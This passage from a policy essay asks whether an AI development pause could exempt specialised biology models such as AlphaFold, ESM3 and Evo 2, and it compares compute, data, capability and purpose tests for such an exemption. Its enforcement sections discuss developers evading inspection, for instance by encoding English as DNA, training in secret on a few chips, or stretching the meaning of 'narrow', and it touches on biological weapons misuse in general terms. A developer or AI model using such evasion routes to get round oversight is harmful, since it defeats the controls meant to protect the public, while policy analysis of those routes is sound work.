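Defenders of frontier models can reply that a general model could make trials less of an obstacle by improving their design, finding suitable patients and preparing documents for regulators. A protein predictor is poorly suited to these tasks. Fasterplease reports that about half of the three years Goldman Sachs expects AI to save comes from the earliest stage of discovery, and much of the rest from faster recruitment and data analysis in trials.

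The most concrete evidence comes from Anthropic's report on its work with drug developers. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*, Bristol Myers Squibb used Claude to assess plans for a clinical study and estimate its chances of success. An executive said one prompt produced an analysis that would otherwise have taken days. At the biotechnology company Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven more, and cut the checking time from over 25 hours to under three.

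Inc. Russia reports that Claude wrote the first draft of a regulatory document for Enveda in four hours, compared with about three months by hand. If the whole project had been waiting on that draft, the time saved would shorten a 12-year project by about 2 percent. If other work could have continued while chemists wrote the draft, using Claude would save money but no time.

These are claims by Anthropic and its partners. Nobody has yet compared Bristol Myers Squibb's forecasts with its trial results, which would be the useful test. The models that did this work would also stay in use if there were a pause in late 2026.

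In another of Anthropic's examples, reported by Inc. Russia, the founder and sole employee of Mithril Medicine used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. He went from an idea for treating two rare muscular dystrophies to encouraging results in mice in less than 18 months, which is quick for one person. But human trials cannot begin before the end of 2028, so he will wait longer for the first patient than he took to get the mouse results.

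Even an instant decision by the US Food and Drug Administration would take less than a year off the total, because the agency normally aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it. Governments can shorten the wait without better AI. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome. Testing was then unusually fast because governments paid in advance, companies overlapped the trial phases and volunteers caught the virus quickly. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would have advance funding and overlapping phases, but its volunteers would develop the disease slowly.

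Amodei argues more convincingly that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If a weak drug needs 400 patients in each group, one with twice the effect needs only 100, and the company can recruit them much sooner. In the first human trial of the leukaemia drug imatinib, which began in 1998, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took the higher doses. American regulators approved the drug in 2001.

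Imatinib worked so well because it blocks the abnormal protein that drives the disease, a protein scientists had identified years earlier. A well-chosen target can therefore raise the chance of success and shorten the trial. Researchers found this target without AI, and few diseases have such a simple cause.

Evidence that general AI chooses better drug candidates is promising but limited. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs he thought might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. Google DeepMind reports that neither of Peltz's choices helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This kind of improvement matters most in the worked example, because the system found better candidates as well as more of them. But this was one comparison of five drugs, and liver cells in a dish often respond to drugs that later fail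 in patients.

Genetics offers better evidence for choosing drug targets. Minikel and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trial to approval when human genetic evidence linked the target to the disease. Researchers got that evidence by collecting DNA and medical records from many people, so a government that wanted more cures during a pause could start by funding more of this collection.

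## Whether an exemption can be drawn and enforced

An exemption for specialised systems is useful only if officials can recognise them, preferably before anyone trains them. The proposals described earlier rely on four kinds of test: how much computation the training takes, what data the model learns from, what the model can do, and what its developers intend it for. Any of these tests would separate AlphaFold 2 from ChatGPT, but they give conflicting results for many of the systems that biologists have built since.

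### Six real systems

| System | Training compute | What it learned from | Human language |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Protein sequences and structures | None |
| AlphaFold 3 | Roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Structures of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules | None |
| ESM3 (largest version) | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.78 billion proteins | Keywords for a protein's function |
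| Evo 2 (largest version) | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.3 trillion DNA letters | None |
| C2S-Scale (largest version) | About 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all from its base model | General text and code, then data on cells | Reads and writes English |
| Robin | Little or none of its own | Whatever its language models learned from | Reads and writes English |

EvolutionaryScale, the company that Rives's team founded before joining Biohub, built ESM3. A biologist gives the model part of a protein's sequence or structure, or keywords for what the protein should do, and it fills in the rest. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, and Biohub's *ESM3* confirms that its training took more than 10^24 FLOP.

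Google and Yale University released C2S-Scale in October 2025. It represents a cell as a "sentence", a list of gene names ordered by how active each gene is, so that a language model can process it. The largest version started from Gemma 2, a Google language model with 27 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens (word fragments), many of them from web text. Gemma 2's training took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, by the same rule of thumb that gave Evo 2's compute and that *C3P* (2026) uses to compare biological models. Training it further on cell data took just over a billion more tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP for one pass, less than a ten-thousandth of the total.

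FutureHouse assembled Robin from agents that run on other companies' language models, so there was no large training run for anyone to inspect.

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of the four to check, because large training runs need chips that inspectors can count. A compute limit also leaves most biological models unaffected. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by a research institute that tracks AI development, covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Only a few had compute estimates, and these ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest biological training runs were about a hundred times smaller than frontier ones.

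But the largest biological models do exceed 10^24 FLOP, ESM3 by 7 percent and Evo 2 by a factor of about two. A flat cap at that level would have stopped both, although neither can hold a conversation. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a new training run of either size would need an exemption. Scientists could keep using the existing copies. If inspectors approved, they could also train a new model the size of Evo 2's smaller, 7-billion-parameter version. Even with all 9.3 trillion DNA letters, that would take only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

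How soon a cap would affect narrower tools depends on how quickly their use of compute grows. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised predictors such as AlphaFold. It estimates that compute for the largest predictors has recently grown 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to AlphaFold 3 would reach 10^24 FLOP around 2028. But the growth rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold a year, so reaching that level could take less than two years or more than thirty.

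Even AlphaFold's compute is uncertain. The estimates in the table are based on the chips and training days that DeepMind reported, assuming the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. Aguirre's ratio implied about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, whereas FMAI Hub's *Evo 2* puts Evo 2 at about 150 times AlphaFold's compute, which implies 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for AlphaFold. Neither source specifies which version of AlphaFold it means. Miotti's treaty would have regulated AlphaFold 2 if its compute matched the estimate from its chips, which is probably better, but not if it matched Aguirre's figure.

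A compute limit also doesn't cover Robin, or any general model that can be trained efficiently enough to stay under it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^23 FLOP could in three years produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP today. They therefore want to restrict research on training methods as well as the size of training runs.

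PauseAI suggests requiring a permit for models with more than a billion parameters. This would cover many university models that Scher and colleagues would let anyone train without asking. A billion-parameter model would have to learn from about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach even 10^22 FLOP, which is more than twice the 771 billion unique tokens in ESM3's training data.

### Training data

A regulator could instead base the exemption on a model's training data, as Yudkowsky did when he considered an exception for AI trained only on biology, without internet text. This test suits Evo 2 well because the model was trained on DNA and produces DNA. An inspector could confirm both by checking the training data and the set of symbols the model can read and write.

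ESM3 is slightly harder to classify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) says that it receives no human-language input at any stage, but also describes users prompting it with keywords. Those keywords come from a curated protein database and hardly count as internet text, so ESM3 would probably pass. C2S-Scale would fail, although its developers built it to study cells. The web text it was trained on is also part of what makes it useful, because biologists can question it in English and it can draw on what Gemma 2 had already learned about genes.

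A looser version of the test has the opposite fault. President Biden's 2023 order set its lower reporting threshold for models trained on "primarily" biological sequence data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* points out that a large language model could be trained on every known protein sequence and still have mostly text in its training data. Epoch counted about 7 billion sequences. If the average protein has 300 amino acids, that is about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the roughly 10 trillion that a run of 10^25 FLOP typically uses. Such a model might have learned more biology than a specialised model covered by the lower threshold. Epoch cites an existing model, Galactica, a scientific language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on text but partly on protein and gene databases.

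Models trained on similar data can also have different abilities. *AI for Biologists* (2026) compares models that learned from similar sequences in different ways. ESM2 learned by predicting hidden amino acids from those around them, and it can assess a mutation in a protein it has never seen. ProGen2 and Evo learned to predict each token from the ones before it, which makes them well suited to generating new sequences. A rule based on training data would treat these models alike, even if a regulator cared only about the ones that design new proteins or DNA.

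### What the system can do

A limit based on what a model can do would come closest to addressing what worries people. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* says the group wants to restrict models that can do things like manipulate people, plan strategically and write code. But PauseAI concedes that nobody can easily predict a model's abilities before training. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a limit on ability, and they base theirs on compute only because they think such predictions are impossible.

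The problem is smaller than they suggest for purely biological models. A model that can output only amino acids cannot learn to write malware during training, however large it gets. An official could therefore rule out the abilities that PauseAI lists by checking the model's inputs and outputs in advance. This check would not work for C2S-Scale, which writes English, or stop someone from connecting a protein model to an agent that plans.

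It is harder to judge how broad a model is than whether it handles language. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures and later adapted it to predict which mutations disrupt a protein's function. A model that designs proteins, predicts their shapes and labels their functions might count as doing one job or several.

Qureshi and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act doesn't say whether a model that is general only within biology counts as general. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count, so even the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, might qualify. The European Commission's guidelines suggest it wouldn't, because "generate language" there appears to refer to human language.

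Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the rules for general-purpose models don't cover ESM3, and they think the rules should. They mistakenly attribute the largest ESM3's training compute to the smallest, and so conclude that the smallest far exceeds the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. If the smallest was trained on as many tokens as the largest, it needed only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smallest version, which anyone can download, therefore probably falls outside the Commission's test on compute as well as on language.

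The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission could revise them without going through the European Parliament. Qureshi and colleagues want it to do so, perhaps to cover models that do many different tasks within one field. A developer whose exemption by scope depends on the present wording could lose it if the guidelines change.

### Purpose

People who say that cancer research should be exempt usually mean an exemption based on purpose. Scher and colleagues use purpose to protect drug discovery research, and the EU uses it to exempt AI built solely for science. Regulators have experience with this kind of test, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies medical devices partly by their intended use. But the FDA assesses a finished product with a label, whereas a limit on training has to apply before there is a product.

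Many biological models have no single purpose at that stage. Epoch AI found that 253 of the models in its survey, about one in five, were adaptations of an earlier model. Researchers had most often adapted ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta, which was the starting point for 58 of them. An official who had to approve ESM-2 by its purpose would have had to guess what it would be used for.

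A purpose test is also the easiest to pass, whether or not the developer is honest. Amodei sincerely expects frontier models to cure diseases. If a stated medical aim were enough, Anthropic and its competitors could truthfully claim the exemption for their next general models.

### How existing rules sort the six

The table shows how four of the rules would apply to each system if its developers were starting now. It treats Gemma 2 and Robin's language models as already built.

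| System | Scher and colleagues' treaty | PauseAI's suggested size limit | Yudkowsky's conditions | EU test for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | No approval needed | No permit | Meets them | Outside |
| AlphaFold 3 | Needs approval | No permit | Meets them | Outside |
| ESM3 (largest) | Banned without a carve-out | Needs a permit | Probably meets them | Outside, because it doesn't generate language |
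| Evo 2 (largest) | Banned without a carve-out | Needs a permit | Meets them | Outside, because it doesn't generate language |
| C2S-Scale (largest) | No approval needed for the cell training | Needs a permit | Fails | Its base model is inside |
| Robin | No training run to approve | No training permit | Fails | Its language models are inside |

The treaty and Yudkowsky's conditions give opposite results for the last four systems. Scher and colleagues would prohibit a new Evo 2, which cannot talk, but let a laboratory turn an old chatbot into C2S-Scale without seeking permission. Yudkowsky would consider allowing Evo 2 but not C2S-Scale. The results differ because the treaty is meant to stop general models from getting better, and a little extra training on cell data hardly improves them. Yudkowsky wanted to shut down large training runs, so he asked which few were safe enough to continue.

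Robin is a difficult case for all four. The treaty and PauseAI's training permit do not address it, although PauseAI also wants its proposed agency to approve deployments, which might cover an agent like Robin. Yudkowsky's conditions exclude it. The EU rules apply to the companies that supply its language models, which provide most of its abilities.

Combining tests would produce fewer mistakes than using any single one. Officials could ignore small training runs and allow larger ones if the model neither reads nor writes human language or computer code. This would exempt all four purely biological models in the table, including the two that exceed 10^24 FLOP. It would not help C2S-Scale, Robin or other systems that build on a general model.

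### The incentive to stretch "narrow"

An exemption also has to be hard for companies to exploit. PauseAI acknowledges that a ban on general models creates "strong incentives to stretch the definition" of narrow AI, so it leaves "narrow" undefined and relies on its three tests of size, compute and expected ability. But its ban applies only to "large, general AI models", so someone still has to decide what "general" means. A company could argue that its model isn't general rather than that it is narrow.

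Millidge warns that his own selective pause would require inspectors to watch continuously which datasets and practice tasks went into every large training run, to keep out training in AI research. He expects developers to argue that practice in AI research also makes a model better at biology and should therefore be allowed. If regulators accepted this argument, they could end up permitting the self-improving system they meant to prevent.

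The argument would be hard to refute because it is partly true. Biologists need agents that can write code, analyse large datasets and sometimes train small models, which are also basic skills in AI research. Officials could limit how much training in these skills a biology model receives, but nobody knows how much would be too much. A simple compute cap avoids the problem, and Millidge concedes that such a cap is very hard to game.

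### Approved methods and inspection

Scher and colleagues combine a cap with inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve a training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began. During training, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It would approve some small changes to the training procedure in advance, and developers would have to report any they made.

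Inspectors could check most biological models fairly easily. Proteins are mostly built from 20 amino acids and DNA from four bases, so a model such as Evo 2 needs only a tiny vocabulary. A developer could disguise English text as DNA by encoding it in four letters, but samples of the data would not match public sequence databases and would lack the statistical patterns of real genomes. Private data would be harder to check, because a drug company might have millions of unpublished sequences and no public data to compare them with.

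The company might also object to showing those sequences to inspectors from two governments. To address this, the draft requires that inspectors be supervised, that what they see be logged, and that they take no data away. Hospitals would need similar protection for patient records. But a developer who refused access could lose permission to train. The article on training also gives inspectors no deadline for their decision, so a small biotechnology company could run out of money while it waited.

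The treaty's list of approved techniques would probably have delayed Evo 2, which uses a new design called StripedHyena 2 to process a million DNA letters at once. The technical body would have had to approve the design before Evo 2 could be trained at that scale, and it might have hesitated because the design could also be used in language models.

Secret training would be difficult at this scale. The treaty lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Even at full speed, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than four to train Evo 2. That would deter a company from trying to build a frontier model in secret, but it would also keep a university that had been refused an exemption from training its model anyway.

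Agents are harder to police because a developer can build a better Robin without training a model. Inspectors would have to watch what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder than detecting a new training run, and that it is unclear how difficult it would be. They considered this gap tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much. By the time of the 2026 pacing letter, automated AI research was the main worry, so their draft would now need stronger rules on use. Those rules would also apply to the agents that biologists use.

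### Whether a selective rule gives companies less reason to cheat

Millidge gives one reason a selective pause might be easier to enforce than a total halt. A total halt could destroy the AI companies, so they would have a strong reason to resist or evade it. A selective pause would leave them rich, with products they could lose if they were caught breaking it.

PauseAI argues almost the reverse, expecting a ban to reduce secret development by removing the business incentive to build the forbidden models. Both arguments can be right, because a company is least likely to cheat when its legal products make money and it cannot sell its illegal ones. A vague medical exemption weakens the second condition, since the company could sell a forbidden general model as a medical assistant.

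During a pause, AI companies would probably earn most of their legal profits from existing chatbots and coding assistants rather than from medicine, because drugmakers keep much of the value that specialised tools create. Millidge's argument is therefore a better reason to leave current general models on the market than to exempt biology.

Under a selective rule, companies would also keep the chips, engineers and data centres they need to cheat, and could return to frontier training quickly if the rule collapsed. Scher and colleagues accept this danger in their own plan. They write that if the world gave up its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer to keep the chips under supervision because of the benefits. Governments may also have military reasons to cheat, which commercial profits would do little to change.

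### Misuse of specialised models

Specialised systems can be dangerous too. A protein model is unlikely to escape human control, but someone could use a biological model to help create a biological weapon, even if the model cannot talk or plan.

Experts disagree about how much today's models add to this risk. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make several of the steps toward such a weapon easier. They base this on the model's documentation and their own judgement, not experiments, and acknowledge that obtaining materials and laboratory access remains a serious obstacle. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools probably do not make an attack more likely. They assessed the freely available version of ESM3, whose developers left some viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of its training data.

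Developers of biological models rarely document precautions of this kind. Epoch AI found safeguards for 95 percent of the frontier language models in its survey but only 1.4 percent of the other models. This comparison exaggerates how careless biology developers are, because many of the models are small tools that may not need safeguards. Epoch also did not assess whether the safeguards worked. Anyone can download and modify about 23 percent of the models, which makes it hard to restrict access to them later.

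Regulators could restrict the most sensitive data instead of the models. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* explains why nobody knows how well this would work. Living things share ancestors, so a model might learn from harmless organisms some of what regulators had tried to withhold, in which case the restriction would achieve little. Otherwise, it would reduce the risk but also make the models less useful to vaccine researchers.

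These risks are why the 2023 American order set a lower threshold for biological models. At least three models exceed it: ESM3, Evo 2 and xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model that used about 6 × 10^23 operations. All three could have gone ahead under the order, because it only required American developers to report on safety testing and security. A government could therefore exempt biological models from a pause and still regulate their misuse, by requiring reports and limiting access to the few it considers most dangerous. Scientists would have more paperwork and some would have to apply for access, but that would hinder medicine much less than a ban on training.
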